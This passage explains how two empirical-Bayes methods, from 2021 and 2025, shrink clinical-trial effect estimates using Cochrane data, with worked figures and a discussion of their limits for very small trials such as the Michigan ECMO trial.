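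The 2025 method avoids the problem by estimating the distribution of the effects. For a trial with an estimate of 0.7 on a standardised scale and a standard error of 0.7, the earlier method shrinks the estimate to 0.39 and gives a 76% probability that the direction is right. The 2025 method shrinks it to 0.24 and gives a probability of 72%, because an effect as large as 0.7 is unusual among the treatments in the database, however small the trial. Both priors come from the same Cochrane data, so analysts who have chosen a collection of trials must still decide which quantity's distribution to estimate.

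Neither version suits the smallest trials. The 2021 paper treats the noise as normal and the standard error as known, which its authors consider appropriate from about 60 patients upwards. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* relaxes this by using the *t* distribution, but still leaves out trials with fewer than ten patients. In the Michigan ECMO trial of twelve infants, the missing information was the death rate without ECMO, which a database of other treatments for other diseases does not contain.
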